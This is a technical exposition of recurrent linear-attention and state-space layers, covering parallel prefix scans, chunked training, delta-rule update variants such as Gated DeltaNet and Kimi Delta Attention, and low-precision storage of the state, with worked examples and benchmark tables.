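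To save parameters, this variant computes one value per head and rescales its entries in four learned ways, so its four values are not independent. Rochau built a version with separate values and found that it helped small models on the hardest level of a recall test with overlapping keys of several tokens. But in language models of about 500 million parameters, each trained only once, the separate values did not lower the loss, and Mamba-3 with several pairs per token remained the best of the models compared.

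Lahoti and colleagues use their three changes to argue against treating linear attention and SSMs as a single subject. They say the changes follow naturally from the theory of dynamical systems but are hard to motivate if the layer is seen as an associative memory. Discretization has no counterpart in the memory view. In one version of that view, the state is the solution of a regression problem and the decay is the weight of a penalty term, so the decay cannot sensibly be a complex number.

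This argument is better at explaining where ideas come from than what the layers compute. Their own derivations show that the new write rule changes the mask and that the rotation is a position encoding on keys and queries. They also concede that the reason for writing several key-value pairs was computational and that other recurrent models could do the same. Rotations are hard to explain if the layer is read as doing regression, but they fit the simpler picture of a matrix that stores values under keys, where each key rotates as well as decays between the write and the read.

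## Computing every prefix state in parallel

Models whose transition varies from token to token, such as Mamba, cannot train by convolution as S4 does, so they need another way to compute all $n$ prefix states without $n$ sequential steps. A standard algorithm for running totals does this for any recurrence that is linear in the state.

### One template for every update

Once the model has read a token, the update is a fixed function of the old state. It multiplies the state by a matrix $E$ and adds a matrix $f$. Write this affine map as a pair:

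$$(E, f):\quad S \mapsto E S + f$$

Applying $(E_1, f_1)$ and then $(E_2, f_2)$ gives $E_2(E_1 S + f_1) + f_2$, which is again a matrix times $S$ plus another matrix. The rule for combining two steps into one is therefore

$$(E_2, f_2) \circ (E_1, f_1) = (E_2 E_1,\; f_2 + E_2 f_1)$$

This rule is associative. Combining steps 3 and 2 first gives $(E_3E_2,\; f_3 + E_3 f_2)$, and combining that with step 1 gives

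$$(E_3E_2E_1,\; f_3 + E_3 f_2 + E_3E_2 f_1)$$

Combining steps 2 and 1 first gives $(E_2E_1,\; f_2 + E_2 f_1)$. Then combining with step 3 multiplies the second part by $E_3$ and adds $f_3$, which gives the same result. Since the state starts at zero, the second part of the combined map for tokens 1 to $t$ is the prefix state $S_t$.

Yau and colleagues show that most recent fast recurrent layers fit this template. The table gives their list in the notation with a $d_k \times d_v$ state, and adds Mamba-2 and Kimi Delta Attention from a similar list in *LeapQuant* (2026).

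| Model | $E_t$ | $f_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $I$ | $k_t v_t^T$ |
| RetNet | $\gamma I$ | $k_t v_t^T$ |
| Mamba-2 | $a_t I$ | $k_t v_t^T$ |
| Gated linear attention | $\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ | $k_t v_t^T$ |
| DeltaNet | $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T$ | $\beta_t k_t v_t^T$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $a_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T)$ | $\beta_t k_t v_t^T$ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T)\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ | $\beta_t k_t v_t^T$ |
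| S4, per channel | $\bar A$ | $\bar B x_t$ |
| Mamba, per channel | $e^{\Delta_t A}$ | $\Delta_t B_t x_t$ |

DeltaNet and the two models below it use the delta rule. In S4 and Mamba, the template applies to each column of the state separately.

### The scan on four tokens

With a single-entry state and four tokens whose pairs are $(0.5, 4)$, $(0.5, 3)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0.5, 6)$, running the recurrence token by token gives the states 4, 5, 6 and 9. The Blelloch scan, described in 1990, finds the same states in two passes over a binary tree.

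The upward pass combines neighbours. Tokens 1 and 2 give $(0.25,\; 3 + 0.5 \cdot 4) = (0.25, 5)$, and at the same time tokens 3 and 4 give $(0.5,\; 6 + 0.5 \cdot 1) = (0.5, 6.5)$. Combining these two results gives $(0.125,\; 6.5 + 0.5 \cdot 5) = (0.125, 9)$ for the whole text.

The downward pass gives each node of the tree the combined map for all tokens before it. Nothing precedes the whole text, so the root receives $(1, 0)$, the map that leaves the state unchanged. Each left child copies the map its parent received, and each right child combines that map with its left neighbour's total. The node for tokens 1 and 2 therefore receives $(1,0)$, and the node for tokens 3 and 4 receives $(0.25, 5)$. At the next level, the four tokens receive $(1,0)$, $(0.5, 4)$, $(0.25, 5)$ and $(0.25, 6)$. The second numbers, 0, 4, 5 and 6, are the states just before each token. Applying each token's own update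 to these states gives 4, 5, 6 and 9.

Four tokens take four rounds this way, no fewer than with the loop. But the number of rounds is $2 \log_2 n$, which is only 32 for 65,536 tokens, and the scan needs only about twice as many combinations as the loop. Martin and Cundy applied the method to linear recurrent networks in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017). Before that, people usually ran recurrent networks on parallel processors by processing many texts at once.

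The scan fails for a nonlinear recurrence because it needs a compact way to write down the composite of several steps. Associativity is not the obstacle, since *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) points out that function composition is always associative. Two affine maps compose into another affine map of the same size, but two steps of the form $h \mapsto \tanh(ah + b)$ compose into $\tanh(a_2 \tanh(a_1 h + b_1) + b_2)$, which no single choice of $a$ and $b$ can express.

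Danieli and colleagues get round this with their repeated linear approximations, each of which takes one parallel pass. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, needs only one parallel pass, because the gradients follow a linear recurrence once the states are known.

### Working in chunks

The scan is rarely the fastest method for a matrix-shaped state. A plain implementation writes out a state for every token. With $d_k = d_v = 128$, each state has 16,384 numbers per head, compared with 384 for the query, key and value together. The scan also multiplies element by element, while graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units built for matrix products.

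The practical alternative is to cut the text into chunks of $C$ tokens and compute states only at the boundaries. Let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of one chunk as rows, and let $S$ be the state when the chunk begins. For plain linear attention,

$$O = Q S + \left((QK^T) \odot M\right) V, \qquad S_{\text{next}} = S + K^T V$$

The first term of $O$ uses the state to account for every token before the chunk. The second term is the masked, attention-like form restricted to tokens within the chunk. With a decay, the mask $L$ replaces $M$, and products of the decays scale the remaining terms.

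Dao and Gu organise the computation in four steps:

1. Every chunk computes its outputs as if the state had been zero at its start.
2. Every chunk computes its final state on the same assumption.
3. A short recurrence over the $n/C$ chunks turns these into the true boundary states.
4. Every chunk adds what its true starting state contributes to its outputs.

Only step 3 runs across chunks, and it is short enough that the choice of algorithm hardly matters. In the four-token example with $C = 2$, step 2 gives 5 for the first chunk and 6.5 for the second. The second chunk's total decay is 0.5, so step 3 gives $0.5 \cdot 5 + 6.5 = 9$.

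With $d_k = d_v = d$, the two products inside a chunk take $2C^2 d$ multiplications, and reading and updating the state take $2Cd^2$. Over $n/C$ chunks that makes

$$2nCd + 2nd^2 = 2nd\,(C + d)$$

Yang and colleagues give the same order of growth and note that the two older forms are its extremes. A chunk length of 1 is the recurrence, and a chunk length of $n$ is the quadratic form. For $d = 128$ and a text of 16,384 tokens the formula gives:

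| Chunk length $C$ | Multiplications per token and head | Chunks in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 16,384 |
| 64 | 49,000 | 256 |
| 128 | 66,000 | 128 |
| 256 | 98,000 | 64 |
| 16,384 | 4,200,000 | 1 |

Computing in chunks of length 128 takes twice the arithmetic of the plain recurrence. The chunked computation is still much faster, because nearly all its arithmetic is matrix products.

In Dao and Gu's 2024 tests, their chunked algorithm for Mamba-2 ran 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba's optimised scan. It overtook FlashAttention-2, then a leading implementation of softmax attention, at about 2,000 tokens and was 6 times as fast at 16,000. Enlarging the state slowed Mamba's scan in proportion but had little effect on the chunked algorithm, which made Mamba-2's larger states practical. These figures are for the layer alone. Dao and Gu caution that a complete Mamba-2 model could still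 train more slowly than a transformer on texts of 2,000 tokens, because half of a transformer's layers are simple feedforward layers that run very efficiently.

Chunks also make it easy to split one long text across several processors. Each processor handles a stretch of the text and passes a single state to the next, so communication grows linearly with the number of processors. In attention, every block of queries must be compared with every earlier block of keys, so communication grows with the square of the number of processors. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) extends the idea to nonlinear updates by combining chunks with the repeated linear approximations used for nonlinear networks.

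### Keeping delta-rule transitions cheap

Combining transitions is easy for most models in the table, because their transitions are numbers or diagonal matrices, and multiplying two of them gives another of the same form. It is harder for the delta rule, because although each transition $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T$ can be described by one vector and one number, a product of many such transitions is in general a full $d_k \times d_k$ matrix. Multiplying full matrices for every token would take far more computation than the rest of the layer.

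*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) avoids this with a result from numerical linear algebra called the WY representation. In the present notation, the product over a chunk is

$$(I - \beta_C k_C k_C^T) \cdots (I - \beta_1 k_1 k_1^T) = I - \sum_{t=1}^{C} k_t w_t^T$$

$$w_t = \beta_t \Big(k_t - \sum_{s<t} (k_s^T k_t)\, w_s\Big)$$

So one extra vector per token is enough, and the full product never has to be written out.

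A similar step deals with the values. The delta-rule update equals $S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t u_t^T$, where $u_t = \beta_t (v_t - S_{t-1}^T k_t)$ is the correction that the token writes. If $S_0$ is the state at the start of the chunk, substituting the earlier corrections for $S_{t-1}$ gives

$$u_t + \beta_t \sum_{s<t} (k_s^T k_t)\, u_s = \beta_t \left(v_t - S_0^T k_t\right)$$

These $C$ equations form a triangular system, in which each unknown depends only on earlier ones. The coefficients on the left depend on the keys and the $\beta_t$ but not on $S_0$, so the layer can invert every chunk's system in parallel, before any boundary state is known. The rest of the computation is chunked linear attention with $u_t$ in place of $v_t$. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) similarly reduces Kimi Delta Attention, which also has a separate decay for each row,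 to one triangular inverse per chunk.

Solving the systems adds on the order of $nC^2$ operations. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) gives a total on the order of $nC(d_k + d_v) + n d_k d_v + nC^2$ for Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. When the chunk length $C$ is at most $d_k$ and $d_v$, the added term is no larger than the others, so the delta rule takes a constant factor more operations than plain linear attention.

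### Sequential-parallel duality

Yau and colleagues call parallel training combined with efficient generation *sequential-parallel duality*. A model has this property, with work $T(n)$ and memory $m(n)$, if it meets two conditions. First, a circuit of total size $T(n)$ can compute all predictions for a text of $n$ tokens, with a depth that grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. Second, during generation, the model can process each new token at similarly small depth, using at most $m(n)$ memory. A transformer meets these conditions with $(n^2, n)$, and every model in the table of affine updates meets them with $(n, 1)$.

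Yau and colleagues exclude LSTMs and GRUs, saying that no circuit of less than linear depth can compute their outputs. This claim is too strong if numbers have limited precision, since Merrill and colleagues estimate a depth of order $\log^2 n$ for nonlinear recurrences. But the known circuits of this depth do far more total work than the simple loop.

A scan can run even if its combining rule is not associative. Yau and colleagues use this to define *prefix-scannable models*, in which any learned function may merge the summaries of two neighbouring stretches of text. In their main example, each summary is a list of $c$ vectors, where $c$ is the number of tokens in a chunk. A small transformer takes two such lists as input, and the last $c$ vectors of its output become the merged summary. A second transformer predicts each token of the current chunk from the chunk's earlier tokens and the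 summary of all earlier chunks.

Without associativity the grouping affects the result, so generation has to follow the same tree as training. It does this in the manner of a binary counter, keeping at most one summary for each block size 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After six chunks the model holds a summary of the first four and one of the next two. The seventh chunk adds a summary of its own. When the eighth arrives it merges with the seventh, the result merges with the block of two, and that result merges with the block of four, which leaves a single summary of all eight. The number of summaries therefore grows as $\log n$, to about 20 after a million chunks, while adding a chunk takes fewer than two such merges on average. (Log-linear attention, developed at the same time, also has a memory that grows logarithmically.)

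Yau and colleagues tested recall with MQAR (multi-query associative recall), in which a model reads several key-value pairs and must later recall the values of several keys. Their texts had 8 pairs, and a query could come at any distance from its pair, which is harder than the usual version. With chunks of 64 tokens, the model had perfect accuracy, as did a transformer with access to the full text. With chunks of 32, it made errors at 512 tokens. Mamba failed the task.

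On WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 24.12 with chunks of 32 tokens to 22.45 with chunks of 256, compared with 22.28 for a transformer and 24.7 for Mamba. The recall result is encouraging, but a text of 512 tokens has only eight chunks of 64, so the model never had to hold more than three summaries at once. The test gives little evidence about recall through the many merges of a long text.

### The cost of reading and writing the state

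Parallel methods do not help generation, where moving the state between the processor and its memory takes the most time. For each token, a standard implementation loads the whole state, applies the decay, adds one outer product, reads from the state with the query and writes it back. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.6 arithmetic operations per byte moved for a state with four bytes per entry. An H100 needs about 20 operations per byte to keep even its ordinary arithmetic units busy. As with a key-value cache, processing many texts together doesn't raise the ratio.

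A state of fixed size can therefore require moving more data than a growing cache until the text is quite long. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super is a hybrid model with 40 Mamba-2 layers and 8 attention layers. Each Mamba-2 layer has a state of 4 MiB, as much as an attention layer's cache for 8,192 tokens. This is far more than the 64 tokens calculated earlier for a single head, because each attention layer has just two key-value heads and stores one byte per entry, while each Mamba-2 layer has 128 heads with separate states and stores four bytes per entry. Generation has to both read and write the state, and there are five times as many Mamba-2 layers, so the Mamba-2 layers move more data until the text reaches $8{,}192 \times 2 \times 5 = 81{,}920$ tokens. In measurements, attention became the slower part at about 100,000 tokens.

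ReplaySSM removes most of the writing. It leaves an older state, the checkpoint, in memory and keeps the keys, values and decays of the tokens since then in a small buffer. With $h$ tokens in the buffer, the output is

$$o = \gamma_{1:h}\, S_{\text{ckpt}}^T q + \sum_{j=1}^{h} \gamma_{j+1:h}\, (k_j^T q)\, v_j$$

where $\gamma_{i:h}$ is the product of the decays from token $i$ to token $h$. This is the chunked formula again, for one query at a time. After 16 tokens the method adds the buffer to the checkpoint and starts again. A longer buffer would save more writes, but the model has to read the buffer at every step, and 16 was the best of the lengths tried. Including the buffer, memory traffic for Nemotron-3-Super's states falls to 58 percent.

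Four hybrid models generated tokens 1.20 to 1.47 times as fast as with a tuned version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, when processing 256 texts at a time. They were no faster with a single text.

The buffer also lets ReplaySSM undo steps. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, keeping only those before the first mistake. A transformer drops the rejected tokens' entries from its cache. In a recurrent model, the rejected tokens are already mixed into the state, so vLLM stores a separate copy of the state for every drafted token. ReplaySSM only has to shorten the buffer. On two models with about 120 billion parameters, it reached roughly 1.8 times the throughput of vLLM's speculative decoding.

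Every step still reads the whole checkpoint, since a new query can use any of its entries. *SketchSSM* (2026) tries to reduce the amount of data read by reading from a smaller sketch of the state while still writing to the full state.

### How rounding errors build up

Storing each entry in fewer bits would reduce the traffic further, but it introduces rounding errors that later steps carry forward. Let $D_t$ be the difference between the stored and the exact state, and $e_t$ the error from rounding at step $t$. Subtracting the two recurrences cancels $f_t$ and leaves

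$$D_t = E_t D_{t-1} + e_t$$

The accumulated error follows the same affine recurrence as the state, with rounding errors in place of new content. Liou and colleagues work out the case of a constant decay $\alpha$. If rounding has an average bias $b$, the accumulated bias approaches $b/(1-\alpha)$, which is $2b$ for $\alpha = 0.5$ and $1000b$ for $\alpha = 0.999$. If rounding is unbiased with variance $\sigma^2$, the accumulated variance approaches $\sigma^2/(1-\alpha^2)$. The heads that remember longest therefore accumulate the most error, and without decay the error has no limit.

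Rounding only once every 16 tokens replaces $\alpha$ with $\alpha^{16}$ in these formulas, which lowers the factor of 1,000 to about 63. Liou and colleagues go further and store the checkpoint twice. Most steps read a low-precision copy, but the recurrence continues from a more precise one, so errors in the copy never reach later states. In their tests on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a single 4-bit checkpoint lowered four models' scores by 13 percentage points on average, while a 4-bit copy alongside a 16-bit checkpoint lowered them by 2.4.

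The damage occurred mostly in long answers, as the formulas predict. For Nemotron-3-Super, the single 4-bit checkpoint lost at most 2 points on the half of the questions with the shortest answers, but 21 and 28 points on the two quarters with the longest answers.

Keeping two copies saves traffic but not much storage. *LeapQuant* instead uses a single 8-bit state, also rounded once per 16 tokens, and reduces the error made at each rounding. A few rows and columns of the state hold very large entries, up to 176 times the median in one head, which force a coarse scale on the other entries. *LeapQuant* subtracts four outer products that capture most of the large entries and stores them as four extra key-value pairs at higher precision. It then rescales the rows of what remains before rounding.

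The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model with Gated DeltaNet layers, on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Each 8-bit row adds one measure to the row above it.

| Storage of the state | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 87.9 |
| 16 bits (BF16), rounded at every token | 72.1 |
| 8 bits, rounded at every token | 7.1 |
| 8 bits, rounded every 16 tokens | 82.4 |
| with four extra key-value pairs | 86.6 |
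| with rescaled rows | 87.9 |

The complete 8-bit method averaged 84.4 percent over three models and four tasks each, compared with 84.0 percent for 32 bits. At 4 bits, the average fell to 78.3 percent.

Smaller states also help servers that reuse work across requests beginning with the same text. A transformer's cache for a long prefix contains the cache for every shorter one, but a prefix state cannot be cut back to an earlier point. Servers therefore save copies of the state at intervals, for example every 1,024 tokens, which can fill much of the memory. *LeapQuant* stores these copies in 1.19 bytes per entry instead of 4, which reduced total memory use by 41 to 56 percent in three models.

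## How stored associations interfere, and how update rules correct it

Even without rounding error, a read from a prefix state returns the wanted value mixed with the values of all other stored keys that overlap with the query.

### Signal and noise in a read

Suppose that plain linear attention has stored $n$ pairs and that every key has length 1. Reading with one of the stored keys, $k_j$, gives

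$$S^T k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i^T k_j)\, v_i$$

The sum is the interference. It vanishes for all possible values only if the keys are mutually orthogonal, and a $d_k$-dimensional space can hold at most $d_k$ such keys. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* concludes that storing more than $d_k$ pairs leads to retrieval errors. With $d_k = 128$, these errors start no later than the 129th token.

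Keys are unlikely to be at exact right angles, so the typical overlap between random keys matters. If we rotate the coordinates so that $k_j$ points along the first axis, its overlap with another key is that key's first entry. The squared entries of a key of length 1 add up to 1, and all axes are equivalent for a random direction, so each squared entry averages $1/d_k$. The overlap therefore has mean 0 and variance $1/d_k$.

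Different keys contribute independently, so their variances add. If all values have the same length, the average squared length of the interference is $(n-1)/d_k$ times the squared length of a value. With $d_k = 128$, the interference is typically half as long as the stored value at 33 pairs, equally long at 129 pairs and 2.8 times as long at 1,000 pairs.

Trained keys are not random, which can reduce or increase interference. A model can learn nearly orthogonal keys for different words. But nonnegative features, such as those of $\mathrm{elu}+1$, always overlap positively, so any component the values share adds up in proportion to $n$ instead of cancelling.

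### A third pair in a state with two rows

The earlier two-token example stored $v_1 = (1,2)$ under $k_1 = (1,0)$ and $v_2 = (3,0)$ under $k_2 = (0,1)$. Now a third token arrives with $k_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v_3 = (5,5)$. Plain addition gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 5 \\ 7 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Reading with $k_1$ now returns $(4,5)$ instead of $(1,2)$. Reading with $k_3$ returns $(8, 6.2)$ instead of the value just written, because the state already returned $0.6\,v_1 + 0.8\,v_2 = (3, 1.2)$ for that key before the write.

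The delta rule reads this $(3, 1.2)$ first and writes only the difference from the new value, $(2, 3.8)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.2 & 4.28 \\ 4.6 & 3.04 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now $k_3$ returns exactly $(5,5)$. The old keys still return wrong values, $(2.2, 4.28)$ and $(4.6, 3.04)$, but the errors are smaller than with addition. No matrix of this size could return all three values correctly. Since $k_3 = 0.6\,k_1 + 0.8\,k_2$, any matrix that returns $v_1$ for $k_1$ and $v_2$ for $k_2$ must return $(3, 1.2)$ for $k_3$, not $(5,5)$.

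Writing a new pair changes what the state returns for an old key by the overlap between the two keys, multiplied by the vector written. Addition writes $v_3$, which has length 7.1 here. The delta rule writes the difference between $v_3$ and what the state already returns for $k_3$, which has length 4.3. The delta rule changes old readouts less only when this difference is shorter than $v_3$. If the state had returned something close to $-v_3$ for $k_3$, the difference would be almost twice as long as $v_3$.

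### Decay, fixed and input-dependent

The simplest way to limit interference is to let old content fade. RetNet, from *Retentive Network* (2023), uses one constant per head:

$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T$$

Constant decay limits the noise. With random keys, $d_k = 128$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the noise levels off at about 0.62 times the length of a value, however long the text. But decay also shrinks the stored values. After about 47 tokens, a value has shrunk to 0.62 of its original length, and from then on it is weaker than the noise. Because everything decays at the same rate, the layer cannot keep an important pair longer than the rest or drop a finished topic at once.

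Mamba-2 replaces $\gamma$ with a number $a_t$ computed from the token, which allows both. However, the decay still applies to the whole state of a head. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) object in *Gated Delta Networks* that such a layer can forget one key-value pair only by forgetting all the others equally.

In gated linear attention, Yang and colleagues compute a separate decay for each of the $d_k$ rows of the state:

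$$S_t = \mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\, S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T$$

In the two-row state, $\alpha_t = (1, 0)$ would erase $v_2$ and keep $v_1$, because $k_1$ and $k_2$ lie along the axes. A pair stored under $(0.6, 0.8)$ occupies both rows, so the layer cannot remove it by decay without also removing other content from those rows.

### The delta rule

The delta rule can target any direction, including those that are not along an axis. With a write strength $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, the update is

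$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1}^T k_t\right)^T = \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T\right) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^T$$

Widrow and Hoff introduced the delta rule in 1960 to train simple networks. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* brought it into linear attention and let the model compute the learning rate $\beta_t$ from each token.

It is a step of gradient descent on the recall error for the current pair. The error is $\tfrac12\|S^T k_t - v_t\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to $S$ is $k_t(S^T k_t - v_t)^T$. Subtracting $\beta_t$ times this gradient gives the update above. After the step, the remaining error is

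$$S_t^T k_t - v_t = \left(1 - \beta_t \|k_t\|^2\right)\left(S_{t-1}^T k_t - v_t\right)$$

For a key of length 1, a strength of 0.5 halves the error and a strength of 1 removes it. For a key of length 2, a strength of 1 multiplies the error by −3, and repeated writes would blow up the state. Later models therefore scale their keys to length 1. Longhorn, a related model, instead uses the strength $\delta_t/(1+\delta_t\|k_t\|^2)$ with a positive $\delta_t$, which always leaves between 0 and 100 percent of the error. (Some models allow strengths up to 2, which matters more for tracking step-by-step changes than for recall.)

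If the pair $(k_3, v_3)$ arrives a second time, plain addition makes $k_3$ return $(13, 11.2)$. The delta rule at strength 1 changes nothing because, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* explains, it writes only the difference between the new value and the one already stored. If a text contains "red 4" and later "red 7", a delta-rule layer can overwrite the 4, while an additive layer returns a mixture of both.

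However, each token erases along only one direction. The update doesn't change what a query orthogonal to $k_t$ retrieves, so outdated content stays until a later key overlaps with its key. Clearing a state with 128 rows takes at least 128 such writes. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh suspect that this is why DeltaNet, which uses this rule, does only moderately well on real tasks.

### Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention

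Gated DeltaNet adds Mamba-2's decay to the delta rule:

$$S_t = a_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T\right)S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^T$$

The layer clears its state in one step when $a_t$ is near 0 and applies the pure delta rule when $a_t = 1$. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh compared how well models with 1.3 billion parameters find an item hidden in a long filler text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

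| Model | Passkey, 4K tokens | Passkey, 8K tokens | Number, 4K tokens | Random identifier, 2K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0 | 98.8 | 18.6 | 47.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 65.4 | 30.4 | 56.2 | 47.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 84.2 |

The filler in the passkey test repeats the same few sentences, while the other tests use essays. The results fit the formulas. Repeated sentences produce almost no new corrections, so DeltaNet keeps the passkey, while in Mamba-2 it fades. Essays keep adding new content, which DeltaNet cannot clear away. Decay makes Gated DeltaNet somewhat less accurate than DeltaNet on the passkey but far more accurate on the essay tests, although its accuracy at retrieving the number falls to 29.6 percent at 8,000 tokens.

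Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the recurrent layer of the hybrid model Kimi Linear, replaces the single decay with one per row, as in gated linear attention:

$$S_t = \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T\right)\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^T$$

The order of decay and erasure now matters, because a diagonal matrix with different entries generally doesn't commute with the erasing matrix, whereas a single number does. KDA decays the rows first, then reads and corrects what remains.

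### Separating erasing from writing

In all these delta rules, one number controls both how much of the old value the layer removes and how much of the new one it writes. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, replace it with two vectors computed from the token:

$$S_t = \left(I - k_t (b_t \odot k_t)^T\right)\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + k_t (w_t \odot v_t)^T$$

The erase gate $b_t$ has $d_k$ entries and the write gate $w_t$ has $d_v$, all between 0 and 1. If every entry of both gates equals $\beta_t$, the layer is KDA. If all rows also share one decay, it is Gated DeltaNet. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the same chain of special cases. Setting every entry of $b_t$ to 1 and every entry of $w_t$ to 0 deletes the old value without writing a new one.

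The erase gate determines which rows count towards the old value that the layer subtracts. In the example, with $b = (0, 1)$, $w = (1, 1)$ and no decay, the layer subtracts only the second row's share, $(2.4, 0)$, instead of the full old value, $(3, 1.2)$. Reading with $k_3$ then returns $(5.6, 6.2)$, which is the new value plus the first row's share of the old one.

The write gate adds less than it appears to in the formula, because the value is already a learned function of the token and $w_t \odot v_t$ is just another way to compute a value. The erase gate, however, changes the transition. An ablation by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, which replaced each gate in turn with its average over all entries, is consistent with this. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 15.90 to 16.12 when the write gate was averaged and to 16.55 when the erase gate was averaged.

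The main comparison uses models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. All the recurrent models have the same state size. The retrieval column shows the average score on six tasks, such as extracting facts from documents of up to 2,000 tokens. In the needle test, the model must pick out one of several hidden items by its key.

| Model | Perplexity | Commonsense (%) | Retrieval (%) | Multi-key needle, 4K tokens (%) |
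|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 16.79 | 51.82 | 26.84 | 21.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.40 | 52.07 | 28.09 | 27.8 |
| KDA | 16.81 | 52.28 | 28.67 | 28.0 |
| Mamba-3, four pairs per token | 16.45 | 52.39 | 28.35 | 18.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 15.90 | 53.11 | 29.88 | 37.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 without delta correction | 16.28 | 52.58 | 29.08 | 30.9 |
| Transformer | 19.22 | 50.86 | 38.07 | 38.2 |

Gated DeltaNet-2 is the best recurrent model in every column. However, on one other needle test, with random identifiers at 4,000 tokens, it scored 31.8 percent and Gated DeltaNet scored 60.6 percent. On the retrieval tasks, all the recurrent models are within about three points of one another, and the transformer is another eight points ahead.

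A control model without the delta correction keeps both gates but adds new pairs directly to the decayed state, and applies $b_t$ to the query instead. The full model beats it by 7 to 18 points on three needle tests, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that the gates alone cannot explain the gains in retrieval. But the control also beats KDA, which makes delta corrections, in every column of the table. Much of the full model's advantage over KDA therefore seems to come from the gates.

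Another comparison used three hybrids that differed only in their recurrent layers. Each had 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active per token, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Average scores on knowledge, code, mathematics and commonsense tests were 60.14 percent with Mamba-2, 61.25 percent with KDA and 62.67 percent with Gated DeltaNet-2.

### Erasing at a different key

Gated DeltaNet-2 still makes its correction along the current key. Whatever its gates are, the correction changes nothing for a query at right angles to $k_t$. If a token makes something stored in such a direction obsolete, only the decay can remove it, along with other content in the same rows. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, therefore add a separate erase direction $e_t$ of length 1 and an erase strength $\gamma_t$:

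$$S_t = \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T\right)\left(I - \gamma_t e_t e_t^T\right)\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^T$$

For example, the layer can clear whatever the state returns for $(0.8, -0.6)$ while writing under $(0.6, 0.8)$. The erase step comes first so that it cannot damage the new value. Training treats each token as two delta steps, an erase and a write, so the existing chunked algorithms still work.

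The model uses the extra direction. In heads where rows kept at least 90 percent of their content per token on average, the new step accounted for 69 percent of the total erasing strength. The absolute cosine between the erase direction and the key averaged 0.105, not far above the 0.07 expected for two random directions in 128 dimensions. However, KDA was better at returning old values for their original keys, so the extra step frees space in memory but does not improve memory in every respect.

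Li and colleagues, a different team from the earlier rules' developers, also compared those rules. They trained hybrids with 2.5 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using softmax attention in every fourth layer. Averaged over six benchmarks, Gated DeltaNet scored 27.58 percent, KDA 27.81, Gated DeltaNet-2 28.14 and their own rule 28.44, while a pure transformer scored 27.75. The scores span less than one point. In a larger model family, their rule led KDA by 1.07 points, but the lead shrank to less than half a point after further training on longer texts.

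Three papers have now compared Gated DeltaNet with KDA, and they disagree about how much separate decays per row help.

| Comparison | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 1.3B: perplexity | 16.40 | 16.81 |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 1.3B: retrieval (%) | 28.09 | 28.67 |
| *Switching Linear Attention*, 374M: perplexity | 27.7 | 23.4 |
| *Switching Linear Attention*, 374M: retrieval (%) | 19.2 | 20.3 |
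| Li and colleagues, 2.5B hybrid: six benchmarks (%) | 27.58 | 27.81 |

KDA's perplexity is slightly worse in one paper and far better in another, where it also beats a transformer by almost five points. Differences this large probably come from training settings or implementations as well as the update rule. The gains in retrieval and on benchmarks are consistent but small, between 0.2 and 1.1 points.

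### Balancing the rows when reading

When each row has its own decay, the slowly decaying rows dominate reads. Independent writes build up in a row as unbiased rounding errors do, so a row with a decay of 0.999 grows about ten times as large as one with a decay of 0.9. In *Muir*, Gangavarapu, Tabak and Schaefer (2026) find that this imbalance forces Gated DeltaNet-2 to erase more strongly, which destroys stored pairs too early. Their model multiplies the entries of each query by learned weights that even out the rows' contributions.

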